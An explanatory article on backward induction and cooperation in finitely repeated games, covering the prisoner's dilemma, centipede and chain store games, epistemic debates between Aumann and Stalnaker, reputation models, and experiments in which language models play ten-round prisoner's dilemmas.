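# Backward induction and cooperation when AI agents play finitely repeated games

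## Finitely repeated games, subgame perfection and backward induction

In a finitely repeated game, the same players play one game, called the stage game, a fixed number of times, and after every round each player sees what the others did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives rival firms setting prices and rival countries setting military budgets as standard applications. In both, what one side does this year can affect how the other side treats it next year.

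Backward induction solves a game from its last decision to its first, assuming best play at each later point. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known horizon, meaning that both players know exactly how many rounds they will play, it implies that self-interested players never cooperate, not even in the first of a hundred rounds. By this classical argument, repetition does not help in such a game, even though it seems to make cooperation easier by letting players punish bad behavior in later rounds.

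Few people play the backward induction solution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. AI agents built on large language models (programs trained on text that write a reply to a prompt) often cooperate too. Researchers disagree about why these agents depart from the backward induction solution. The agents may be making a mistake, responding rationally to a partner who may not be strictly self-interested, looking only a few rounds ahead, or following a norm that the model learned in training.

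### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the standard payoffs below in his 1980s work on the game. The row player's points come first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defection is therefore better in a single game whatever the partner does, even though two defectors earn only 1 each and two cooperators would earn 3 each.

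Suppose the same two players play exactly ten rounds. Each scores a total of 30 points if both cooperate in every round, and 10 if both defect in every round. Backward induction starts with the players' choices in the tenth round.

Suppose the players have cooperated for nine rounds and enter round 10, the last, with 27 points each. A player who defects finishes with 32 points if the partner cooperates and 28 if the partner defects, while a player who cooperates finishes with 30 or 27. Defecting is better in both cases, and it would be better at any other score, because earlier points add the same amount to every outcome. A game theory text on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the general rule that adding a constant to a player's payoffs leaves that player's preferences, and so the equilibria, unchanged. Round 10 is therefore a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after every possible history, and both players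 defect in it.

**Round 9.** Both players will defect in round 10 and get 1 point each, whatever happens in round 9, so cooperating now can't win the partner's cooperation later. Adding that 1 point to every entry of the table turns 3, 0, 5 and 1 into 4, 1, 6 and 2, and defection is again better against either choice.

In round 8 each player can count on 2 further points whatever happens, in round 7 on 3, and so on. By round 1 this constant is 9, and the entries are 12, 9, 14 and 10. Defecting still earns more points than cooperating, whichever move the other player makes. The players therefore defect in all ten rounds and finish with 10 points each, 20 fewer than they could have had by cooperating throughout. The argument doesn't depend on the number of rounds being ten, so a thousand rounds would give the same result.

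We can also see how cooperation breaks down by starting with two cooperative players and asking what each would change. Suppose both use grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects for good. Each scores 30. One of them notices that defecting only in the known final round, called last-round defection, brings 27 + 5 = 32. If the other player foresees this, the best reply is to defect from round 9 on, for 24 + 5 + 1 = 30 points, since waiting until round 10 would bring only 28. The best reply to that is to start in round 8, for 28 points instead of 26. Each step back earns 2 points for the player who takes it, and the process stops only at round 1. Game theorists call this spread of defection to earlier rounds unravelling. In backward induction, the players reason through all the steps before the game begins. Players who learned only from experience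 might go through them one round at a time, over many games.

### Equilibrium on and off the path of play

Stating the result exactly requires the notion of a strategy, which is a complete plan that names a move for every situation the game could reach, including situations that the plan itself would prevent. These situations are called histories. There is one before round 1, four before round 2 (one for each combination of moves in round 1), and sixteen before round 3. A ten-round game has 349,525 in total.

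Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could score more by switching strategies alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In longer games the condition is weak, because a strategy can include bad moves for situations that never come up without lowering the player's score.

The remedy is to apply the test in every subgame. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point on, taken as a game in its own right. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a new subgame begins before each round, after each possible history. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, define a subgame perfect equilibrium as a set of strategies that induces a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, whether or not play reaches it. The corresponding requirement for a single player is sequential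 rationality, which means choosing the best action at every decision point, given their beliefs there. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use an equilibrium concept based on sequential rationality because their players are unsure of each other's payoffs, and subgame perfection is too weak for such cases.

In the ten-round game, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for both players to defect after all 349,525 histories. In every Nash equilibrium, too, both players defect in every round on the path of play. To see why, suppose a Nash equilibrium included cooperation on that path, and consider the last round in which anyone cooperates. A player who cooperates there could instead defect in that round and every later one. This would gain the player at least 1 point in that round (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). It would lose nothing in later rounds, because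 the player was getting 1 point per round from mutual defection, and someone who always defects never gets less than 1. The player would therefore do better by switching, so the original strategies were not a Nash equilibrium.

Subgame perfection adds requirements only for behavior in situations that equilibrium play never reaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a strategy that defects, but would start cooperating once it had itself cooperated twice. Paired with unconditional defection, it forms a Nash equilibrium, since those two acts of cooperation never occur. The pair is not subgame perfect, because cooperating in the subgame after them would earn fewer points than defecting. Anyone who doubts the first-round conclusion must therefore question something more basic than subgame perfection, such as whether the players care only about their own points or correctly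 foresee each other's strategies.

### Selten's chain store and the empty threat

In other games the two concepts give different predictions. *The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) describes the best-known case, in which a chain has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a single local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, gives the payoffs. If the rival stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can accommodate it, which gives each of them 2, or fight it with ruinously low prices, which gives each of them 0.

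With only one town there are two Nash equilibria in which nobody randomizes. In one, the rival enters and the chain accommodates. In the other, the chain plans to fight any entry and the rival, expecting this, stays out. The second is an equilibrium because the rival gets 1 by staying out and would get 0 by entering, while the chain gets its maximum of 5 without having to fight. But in the subgame that begins once the rival has entered, the chain gets 2 by accommodating and 0 by fighting, so it accommodates. Subgame perfection therefore rules out the second equilibrium, which depends on a threat the chain would not carry out.

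With 20 towns, backward induction predicts that every rival enters and the chain never fights. The threat to fight still looks much more sensible here, because later rivals can see what happened to earlier ones. A chain that fought in the first three towns and thereby deterred the other 17 rivals would earn 85, while accommodating everyone earns 40. But in town 20 the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it accommodates and the rival enters. In town 19 a fight would lower the chain's payoff by 2 points and could not change what happens in town 20, so the chain accommodates there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to town 1.

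The abstract of Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* presents the game as one where well-informed players cannot be expected to follow the theory, and links it to the known difficulties with the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. The parallel is close but incomplete. The 20-town game has a Nash equilibrium in which every rival stays out for fear of a fight, so the bad result for the chain depends on ruling out empty threats. The finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has no Nash equilibrium with cooperation to rule out. Mutual defection is already the worst outcome one player can impose on another who defects, so no threat, empty or not, can make a player cooperate in the last round.

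### Solving a centipede game

Backward induction is easiest to follow when players move in turn, and Apt and Simon write it as an algorithm for such games. The algorithm finds a decision after which only final outcomes remain, picks the outcome that is best for the player who decides, and replaces the decision with that outcome. It repeats this until the opening move is settled. Apt and Simon prove that this procedure finds exactly the subgame perfect equilibria of a game, and that there is only one if no player ever has to choose between equally good outcomes. For rounds with simultaneous moves, Hedges (2018), in *Backward Induction for Repeated Games*, describes an extra step that replaces the round with its Nash equilibrium before the induction continues. The ten-round calculation above did this with mutual defection.

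In a centipede game, first described by Rosenthal, two players take turns. On each turn, the mover either takes the larger share of a growing sum, which ends the game, or passes. In the version below, the sum starts at 40 and grows by 40 with each pass, the taker gets 75% of it, and there are six moves. If the second player passes at move 6, the two split the 240 evenly. The last column shows what the mover would get by passing if both players play optimally afterwards.

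| Move | Player | Sum | Taker gets | Other gets | Mover's payoff from passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 40 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | Second | 80 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | First | 120 | 90 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | Second | 160 | 120 | 40 | 50 |
| 5 | First | 200 | 150 | 50 | 60 |
| 6 | Second | 240 | 180 | 60 | 120 |

Backward induction starts at the bottom of the table. At move 6 the second player takes, because taking gives 180 and passing gives 120. That would leave the first player with 60, so at move 5 the first player takes 150. That would leave the second player with 50, so at move 4 the second player takes 120. By the same reasoning, the first player takes 90 over 40 at move 3, the second takes 60 over 30 at move 2, and the first takes 30 over 20 at move 1. The game therefore ends at the first move, with 30 for the first player and 10 for the second.

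Both players would get more if the game ended at move 3 or later than if it stopped at move 1. They would get far more if the second player took at move 6, which would leave the first player with 60 and the second with 180. The game need not end in an even split, since the solution is the same whenever the second player gets less than 180 for the last pass.

Apt and Simon solve a six-move version with other payoffs and also find that every Nash equilibrium ends the game at the first move, as in the prisoner's dilemma. They add that critics sometimes use this counterintuitive solution to question subgame perfection. Rosenthal, one such critic, devised the game to argue that a sensible player should attach probabilities to the other's moves instead of assuming best play. In experiments, people rarely end the game at the first opportunity.

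### When the players do not know the last round

Backward induction needs a last round to start from. An indefinite horizon has none, because the game continues after each round with a stated probability *p* and the players never know that the current round is the last. *Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the standard payoffs to introduce grim trigger, and the same payoffs can be used to work out when it can sustain cooperation.

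Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. A player who cooperates for as long as the game lasts gets 3 points now, 3 in the next round if there is one, and so on. The expected total is

3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3 / (1 − *p*).

A player who defects now gets 5 points once. The partner then defects for good, and the best the player can do is to defect as well, for 1 point in each further round:

5 + *p* + *p*² + … = 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*).

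Cooperation is at least as good if 3 / (1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*p*, or *p* ≥ 1/2.

The answer is the same if a player waits to defect, since after any run of cooperation the remaining game looks just as it did at the start. Once somebody has defected, permanent defection by both players is an equilibrium, so the threat is credible. If *p* is at least 1/2, two players using grim trigger are therefore in a subgame perfect equilibrium and cooperate in every round. Only the relative size of the payoffs matters, so the textbook chapter *Supergames* gets the same threshold for two firms whose profits are five times the standard payoffs. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, punishes more mildly and so requires a higher *p*. A player facing it can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning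 5 and then 0, and this stops being profitable only when *p* reaches 2/3.

A continuation probability of 1/2 is just high enough for cooperation, even though the game then lasts only two rounds on average. A thousand rounds are not enough if both players know the number. At *p* = 0.9 the expected length is ten rounds, as in the worked example, and the only difference is what the players know about the end. Against grim trigger, cooperation then brings an expected 30 points and immediate defection 14.

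A high *p* makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because permanent defection by both players remains an equilibrium for every value of *p*. The players must also not know of any upper limit on the number of rounds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the induction works just as well from a commonly known maximum as from a known last round. If an experimenter announces a 90% chance of continuing but also a cap of 50 rounds, both players would defect in round 50 if they got there, hence in round 49, and so on.

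### When the stage game has several equilibria

Cooperation can also survive a known last round if the stage game has several equilibria, because the players can let their earlier conduct decide which one they play at the end. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare describe the good equilibrium as the reward and the bad one as the punishment. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so play in its last round cannot depend on what happened before, which is why backward induction rules out cooperation there.

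For example, suppose the prisoner's dilemma has a third action, X. If both players choose X, each loses 2 points. If only one does, each loses 3. Mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point, is still an equilibrium. Both players choosing X is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone loses 3 points instead of 2.

Suppose two players play this game twice, and both plan to cooperate in round 1, then defect in round 2 if both cooperated and choose X otherwise. Each gets 3 + 1 = 4 points by following the plan, but would get only 5 − 2 = 3 by defecting in round 1. So both cooperate in round 1, although they know that round 2 is the last. The threat to choose X is credible because neither player can gain by switching from X while the other chooses it. Over ten rounds, the same kind of plan supports nine rounds of cooperation and gives each player 28 points. As the game gets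 longer, the average per round approaches 3.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions, a long enough finite game has subgame perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come arbitrarily close to any feasible, individually rational payoffs of the stage game. Payoffs are individually rational if they give each player at least as much as that player could secure against the most hostile play by the others. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, restate the theorem with the condition that every player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so it does not meet this condition.

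Benoît and Krishna conclude from this that economists have paid too much attention to whether a game is finite or infinite. They construct an infinite game in which the chance of continuing falls towards 1/2, and for some payoffs defection is still the only equilibrium outcome. For them, the important question is whether the players still have enough to lose near the end. This helps in interpreting experiments, because a small change in the rules, such as an extra action or a later game with the same partner, can give players something to lose in what looks like a final round.

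### A language model as a player

Researchers have a language model play a repeated game by giving it a prompt that sets out the rules, the payoffs, the number of rounds (or the chance of another one) and usually a goal, such as earning as many points as possible. The prompt also lists the moves so far and asks for one move. A program reads the move from the reply, combines it with the other player's, adds the result to the history and sends the longer prompt for the next round. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, built their agents along these lines for a donation game, in which one player can give up some of its own payoff to raise another's by a larger amount. Their system prompt, which contains the standing instructions, describes the environment and the agent's self-interested objective. Later prompts supply the agent's observations, a memory of its past rounds,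 the permitted actions and, in some runs, a statement of the game's equilibrium. In a set-up like this, the model carries nothing from one round to the next except the text it receives, and it can use the horizon only if that text includes it. The model also doesn't provide a strategy in the game theorist's sense, which would specify a move for every possible history. A ten-round game shows its reply to only ten of 349,525 histories, so researchers have to write the others into the prompt themselves to learn what it would do after them.

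## The view that rational players defect from the first round

The backward induction argument starts with the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the partner does. A player who wants points therefore doesn't need to assume anything about the partner, and hardly anyone disputes this step. Defenders of the classical view hold that each earlier step requires only slightly stronger assumptions.

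The argument for defecting in round 9 of a ten-round game requires a player to know that the partner is rational and will therefore defect in round 10. For round 8, the player also has to know that the partner knows the same about them, because otherwise the partner might cooperate in round 9 in the hope of a reward in round 10. Each earlier round adds another layer of knowledge, so round 1 requires nine. Someone who accepts the argument for round 9 but wants to cooperate in round 1 has to say which layer fails.

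People have long resisted the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments in the early days of the prisoner's dilemma, and neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects played as the argument implies. A defender of the view can reply that people make mistakes in games, just as they do in arithmetic.

### Aumann's theorem

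The game theorist Robert Aumann (1995) proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* that players reach the backward induction outcome in a game of perfect information, where they move one at a time and see every earlier move, if their rationality is common knowledge. Rationality is common knowledge when all the players are rational, they all know this, they all know that they all know it, and so on.

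A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* writes this for an event *E* as

CK(*E*) = *E* ∩ K(*E*) ∩ K(K(*E*)) ∩ …,

where K(*E*) is the event that all the players know *E*.

The six-move centipede game from the previous section shows why it isn't enough for each player to know that the other is rational. At move 5 the first player takes 150, because passing can't bring more than 120. At move 4 the second player, who knows that the first is rational, foresees this and takes 120. To foresee that in turn, the first player at move 3 has to know that the second player knows the first is rational. Without that layer of knowledge, the first player might reasonably pass up 90 in the hope of getting 150 at move 5. The opening move requires four layers,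 and longer games require more, but common knowledge of rationality supplies enough for a game of any length.

Apt and Simon's formal version uses a set of possible states, each of which fixes a complete strategy for every player. A player can't tell some of these states apart, and knows a fact only if it holds in every state they consider possible. Knowledge in this sense is never false. A player is rational if, at each of their decision points, they know of no other strategy that would give them a higher payoff.

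The proof works backwards. If common knowledge of rationality guarantees the backward induction move at every decision after a certain point, the player who moves at that point knows what will follow each option, and therefore which option pays most. A rational player chooses that option. Apt and Simon assume that no player faces a tie that matters. They also show that the theorem's premise can be met in every such game, by describing a one-state model in which everybody plays the backward induction solution.

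The premise is nevertheless very demanding. Aumann (1998) notes in *On the Centipede Game* that the players may be uncertain about each other's moves and maximize expected payoffs, but that knowledge still requires absolute certainty, so a player who is 99% sure that the partner is rational does not meet the condition.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma needs its own argument

Aumann's theorem applies directly to the centipede game, but not to the prisoner's dilemma, where neither player sees the other's current move.

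A different result applies when players move simultaneously. If players are rational and commonly believe that they are, they choose strategies that survive the repeated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some alternative does better whatever the other players do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this result the fundamental theorem of epistemic game theory, the study of what players know and believe about each other. Only defection survives in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, but strategies that cooperate can also survive when there are two rounds.

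Suppose Ann and Bob play two rounds with the standard payoffs, and Ann is certain that Bob will defect first and then copy her first move. She therefore cooperates in round 1 and defects in round 2, which she expects to earn her 0 + 5 = 5 points, while defecting twice would earn 1 + 1 = 2. Bob might choose the strategy she expects if he were certain that Ann always defects, because it would then earn him 2 points, the most he could get. Someone who always defects might in turn expect the same of their partner. Ann therefore cooperates in round 1 even though everyone in this chain maximizes expected points and believes that the others do too.

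The weak point is Bob's plan to cooperate in round 2, the last round, if Ann cooperates in round 1. Cooperating in the last round would be a mistake, but the plan doesn't lower his expected payoff as long as he is sure that she will defect in round 1. The classical argument rules out such plans by requiring sequential rationality, which means that players must choose optimally even after histories they are certain will never occur. If both players meet this requirement, and this is common knowledge, backward induction implies that both defect from the first round. Critics of backward induction object mainly to this requirement.

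### A move that should not have happened

Backward induction implies that the first player in the six-move centipede game should take 30 at once. Suppose the first player passes instead. The second player can then take 60 or pass. Passing brings the second player 30 if the first player takes at move 3, and 120 if the first player passes again and the second player takes at move 4. The second player therefore does better on average by passing if the chance that the first player passes again is above one in three. Backward induction puts this chance at zero because it assumes the first player is rational, but the first player has just made a move that, according to the same theory, a rational player would not make.

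In *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999), John Broome and Wlodek Rabinowicz write that if the first player passes at move 1, the second player might conclude that the first is not rational. The second player might also conclude that the first is rational but doubts that the second is, or doubts that the second believes the first to be rational. Any of these conclusions would end the common belief in rationality that the argument for taking at move 2 depends on.

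In *Rationality and Backward Induction* (1997), the economist Ken Binmore argues that a rational player stays on the equilibrium path because of what would happen after leaving it. To judge what would happen, a model has to allow for irrational behavior and for how other players would respond to it. Binmore gives the example of a three-move centipede game with a Nash equilibrium in which the first player takes immediately but is indifferent between taking and passing, because the second player would pass with a probability of one third. In the six-move game, the corresponding probability is one seventh. A first player who passes at move 1 gets 20 if the second player takes, and 90 if the second player passes and the first then takes. Passing is therefore better than taking 30 if the second player would pass with a probability of more than one seventh.

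The philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Robert Sugden raised a similar objection to backward induction in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The traditional argument assumes that rational players believe they will still be rational in later rounds, which Pettit and Sugden argued is unjustified. A cooperative first move might change what each player believes about the other. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* offers a repair that needs only the weaker assumption that the players do not believe they will be irrational later. On this account, a decision to defect creates a presumption about later behavior that new evidence can overturn. Two initially rational players would then decide to defect throughout. The repair is less helpful once one of them has cooperated, because cooperation is the kind of evidence that could overturn the presumption.

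Others argued that the assumptions cannot hold throughout the game. The economist Philip Reny held that in games like the centipede, the players cannot maintain a common belief in each other's rationality at every point, because some points can be reached only if a player departs from the theory. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* describes the same kind of inconsistency, and argues that the backward induction solution doesn't need common knowledge. The count of four layers in the six-move game fits her second point, since it shows that a limited amount of knowledge can be enough to solve a game of limited length.

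The philosopher Robert Stalnaker thinks the problem lies in how players reason about what they know will not happen. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), he points out that deciding what to do always involves asking what would follow from the alternatives, including those the player is certain to reject. He constructed a model in which the players have common knowledge of rationality and still don't reach the backward induction outcome.

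### How Aumann and Stalnaker could both be right

At a conference round table in 1998, Aumann stated the theorem that common knowledge of "substantive rationality" implies the backward induction solution, and Stalnaker then stated the theorem that it does not. Substantive rationality means, roughly, that for every point in the game, a player would act rationally if they were to reach it. *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (Halpern, 2000) shows that both theorems are correct, because Aumann and Stalnaker interpreted this "if" differently, though they appeared to use the same definitions.

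In a three-move game, Ann can stop, which gives each player 2 points, or continue. Bob can then stop, for 1 point each, or continue. If he continues, Ann chooses between 0 points each and 3 points each. Backward induction gives both players 3 points, because Bob can rely on Ann to choose 3 over 0 at the end.

Suppose that Ann stops at once because she knows that Bob would stop if she continued. Whether Bob's plan to stop is rational depends on which of his beliefs we use to judge it. Aumann judges it by what Bob actually knows, including that Ann would choose 3 points at the end, so the plan is irrational. Stalnaker judges it by what Bob would believe if Ann had surprised him by continuing. Bob might then no longer trust her to choose 3 points over 0, so stopping would be safer. On this reading, both players are rational, they have common knowledge of it, and they end up with 2 points each.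 Doubts about a partner's rationality can therefore leave the players with fewer points, although they may help in the centipede game and the prisoner's dilemma.

Stalnaker's reading is closer to the position of a player who has seen an unexpected move and has to work with revised beliefs. Aumann had insisted in his 1995 paper that the theorem implied nothing about play off the backward induction path. Binmore replied that without an account of what would happen off the path, we can't tell whether staying on it is rational.

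Aumann's 1998 paper avoids this difficulty for the centipede game by assuming common knowledge only that the players choose rationally at points they actually reach. Suppose move 4 is the latest move that play could reach under this assumption. The first player then knows at move 3 that passing will bring 40, because play will end at move 4. Taking would bring 90, so a rational first player would not pass, and play could not reach move 4. The same reasoning rules out every move after the first. Aumann points out that this proof does not depend on what anyone would do at a point that play never reaches, though in other games the weaker assumption is not always enough.

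A similar proof works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It assumes common knowledge that players act rationally at the points they reach. It follows the earlier argument that no Nash equilibrium includes cooperation, but starts from the latest round in which anyone could cooperate under this assumption. A player who cooperated in that round would know that both players will defect in every later round, and that defecting from that round on would therefore give a higher payoff. So nobody cooperates in that round or any other. Ann's cooperation in the two-round example does not contradict this, because the proof requires knowledge, and she and Bob had only beliefs about each other that could be false.

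Common knowledge of rationality therefore does imply defection from the first round. The objections limit where this result applies, since a player who has seen a partner cooperate can no longer be certain that the theorem's assumption holds. The reputation models in the next section show how even a little doubt at the outset can make cooperation rational for most of a long game.

### Defection as good play in tests of language models

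AI researchers have used the classical view as a standard for judging how models play, treating defection from the first round as good play and cooperation as an error. Akata, Schulz and colleagues take this view of the prisoner's dilemma in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), writing that a rational agent would always prefer to defect when it knows the number of rounds.

Akata and colleagues ran their experiments early in this research, on models that are now several generations old. Their 2023 preprint covered GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The published version covers GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. The models played 1,224 ten-round games across 144 types of game with two players and two actions. Of the 1,224 games, 63 were from the prisoner's dilemma family. The prompt stated the number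 of rounds. Each model had to answer with a single token, in effect one letter, so it could not write out its reasoning before it chose.

Akata and colleagues scored each model by dividing its points by the most it could have earned if both players had tried to maximize its total. In the prisoner's dilemma family, GPT-4 scored highest (0.871), followed by text-davinci-003 (0.841), Claude 2 (0.838), text-davinci-002 (0.807) and Llama 2 (0.731). Akata and colleagues say GPT-4 did well here because it was "particularly unforgiving and selfish". They describe its continual defection as the equilibrium policy but note that it lowers the players' joint payoff.

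The score does not measure how close a model comes to equilibrium. Akata and colleagues also studied one prisoner's dilemma in detail, with 8 points each for mutual cooperation, 5 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 10 for the defector and 0 for the other. In this game, two players would each score 0.5 by always defecting and 0.8 by always cooperating. The five models played it against one another, copies of themselves and three simple programs. The table gives some of the point totals over ten rounds, with each player's average over all eight opponents in the last column.

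| Player | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects | Against GPT-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that always defects | 100 | 50 | 55 | 80 |
| Claude 2 | 98 | 40 | 68 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 45 | 80 | 73 |
| text-davinci-003 | 98 | 20 | 23 | 63 |
| Llama 2 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 51 |

GPT-4 cooperated with its own copy in all ten rounds, including the last, although the equilibrium is to defect in every round. It did the same with the program that always cooperates. Once an opponent had defected, GPT-4 usually defected for the rest of the game. Against a third program, which defected in round 1 and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and defected in every later round. This strategy is much like grim trigger, and it matches equilibrium play only after somebody has defected.

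Backward induction doesn't explain why the program that always defects has the highest average. Three of its eight opponents (Llama 2, text-davinci-002 and the program that always cooperates) cooperated in every round whatever it did, and it earned 100 points from each. It earned only 55 against GPT-4, where cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth would have earned 9 × 8 + 10 = 82. A scoring rule that counts every cooperative move as an error would rank this strategy below constant defection, although it earns 27 points more against GPT-4.

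Further tests cast doubt on whether GPT-4 was reasoning backwards. Akata and colleagues found that it did not change its behavior in the final round, or when they varied the probability that the game would continue. They suggest that it may lack mechanisms for backward induction. If so, its defections agreed with the classical solution for some other reason. Its unforgiving play persisted when they reordered or relabelled the options, but it returned to cooperation in round 3 when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

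In a separate experiment, 195 people played ten rounds against GPT-4. Joint cooperation rose slightly when the model was prompted to predict the person's move before choosing its own, but the participants' average scores did not detectably change. The payoffs and the known number of rounds were the same in both conditions, so the classical view gives no reason to expect a change in cooperation.

### A forecast for more capable agents

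If cooperation under a known horizon is an error, more capable agents should make it less often, because they can follow the argument through more rounds and can expect equally capable partners to do the same. The view therefore predicts that as models improve, pairs of them will cooperate less and start defecting earlier when they know which round is the last. It doesn't predict a similar decline under an indefinite horizon, where cooperation can be an equilibrium. Comparing the two conditions would help to separate backward induction from a general tendency to defect.

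The forecast that capable agents will defect from the first round also assumes that they care only about their own points, and that each is confident that the other is rational and, in turn, considers it rational. An excellent reasoner that meets an opponent like GPT-4 should cooperate until the last round, because that earns more than defecting from the start.

The early results show no simple link between capability and defection. GPT-4 had the best overall score of the five models across the six families of games, but in the detailed prisoner's dilemma it never defected against a copy of itself. Claude 2 defected against its copy in 90% of rounds. These results are weak evidence about current systems because they come from single games between old models that had no chance to reason before choosing. Later experiments, covered in the section on training and reasoning, test directly whether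 reasoning models defect more.

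## The view that cooperating until late can be rational

Common knowledge of rationality implies defection from the first round, but players can be fully rational without this common knowledge. Several theorists have argued that such players may cooperate for most of a game with a known number of rounds. Some argue that a player who thinks the partner might return cooperation has a reason to try it, though never in the last round. Others argue that a player who faces a close copy of itself can expect the copy to make the same choice, which might justify cooperating even in the last round.

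### A partner who might reciprocate

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise defects in every round. With *n* rounds left and no defections so far, a player has two sensible plans. One is to defect throughout. The other is to cooperate once, see what the partner did, and adapt. If the partner turns out to play grim trigger, the player keeps cooperating and defects only in the last round. If the partner defected, the player defects from then on. With the standard payoffs, the plans bring these totals:

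| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Defect throughout** | *n* + 4 | *n* |
| **Cooperate, then adapt** | 3*n* + 2 | *n* − 1 |

Cooperating first gains 2*n* − 2 points against grim trigger and loses 1 point against constant defection. It pays on average if *p*(2*n* − 2) > 1 − *p*, which simplifies to

*p* > 1 / (2*n* − 1).

The threshold is 1/3 with two rounds left, 1/5 with three and 1/19 with ten. At the start of a ten-round game, a player who cooperates risks 1 point for a chance to gain 18. A player who sees a 10% chance that the partner will reciprocate expects 11.3 points from cooperating first and 10.4 from defecting throughout. With one round left, *p* would have to be greater than 1, so the player defects even when certain that the partner will reciprocate.

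Uncertainty about the partner can make cooperation rational only if the partner might reciprocate. If the partner might instead always cooperate, defecting won't put that cooperation at risk, so the player does best by defecting in every round.

### Why a self-interested partner pretends

This calculation assumes that the partner's strategy is fixed. But a partner who cares only about points would not defect from the start if a few rounds of cooperation could make them look like a reciprocator. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) worked out what happens when both players take this into account.

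A three-round game shows the mechanism. Ann cares only about points, and Bob knows this. Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to be committed to grim trigger or to care only about points. The following plans form an equilibrium in which a player who cares only about points defects in every remaining round once either player has defected.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
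| **Bob, if committed** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **Bob, if self-interested** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

A self-interested Bob gets 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 points. Defecting in round 1 would show Ann that he is not committed and earn him only 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, and waiting until round 3 to defect would also earn him 7. Ann gets 11 points if Bob is committed and 4 if he is not, an average of 7.5. She would average 7 if she defected from round 1 or from round 2. So neither gains by changing plans, and both cooperate in round 1 even when both care only about points. Ann learns nothing from Bob's cooperation in that round, because he would have cooperated whether or not he was committed.

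Kreps and colleagues prove a general result for a committed partner who plays tit-for-tat. Their model has two players, Row and Column. Column is self-interested, and so is Row, except that there is a small probability δ that Row can play only tit-for-tat. If a self-interested Row defects after Column has cooperated, it becomes common knowledge that Row is self-interested, and both players defect for the rest of the game. With the standard payoffs, Row can therefore gain at most 4 points over mutual defection by defecting, however many rounds remain.

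Row gains more from imitating tit-for-tat when more rounds remain. By cooperating until Row defects, Column can guarantee itself an expected payoff that grows with the number of rounds left. If Row imitates tit-for-tat, its total ends up within 5 points of Column's, because tit-for-tat never falls behind by more than one exploited round. With enough rounds left, imitation is therefore better than defection. For the standard payoffs, the proof shows that Row imitates tit-for-tat with certainty while more than 2 + 6/δ rounds remain, which is 62 rounds if δ is 10%.

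Kreps and colleagues then show that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on δ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. If we also exclude any equilibrium when another would be better for one player and no worse for the other, nobody defects while more than 3 + 6/δ rounds remain. With δ at 10%, the players therefore cooperate in at least the first 37 rounds of a 100-round game and at least the first 937 of a 1,000-round game, whereas the classical argument predicts no cooperation in either.

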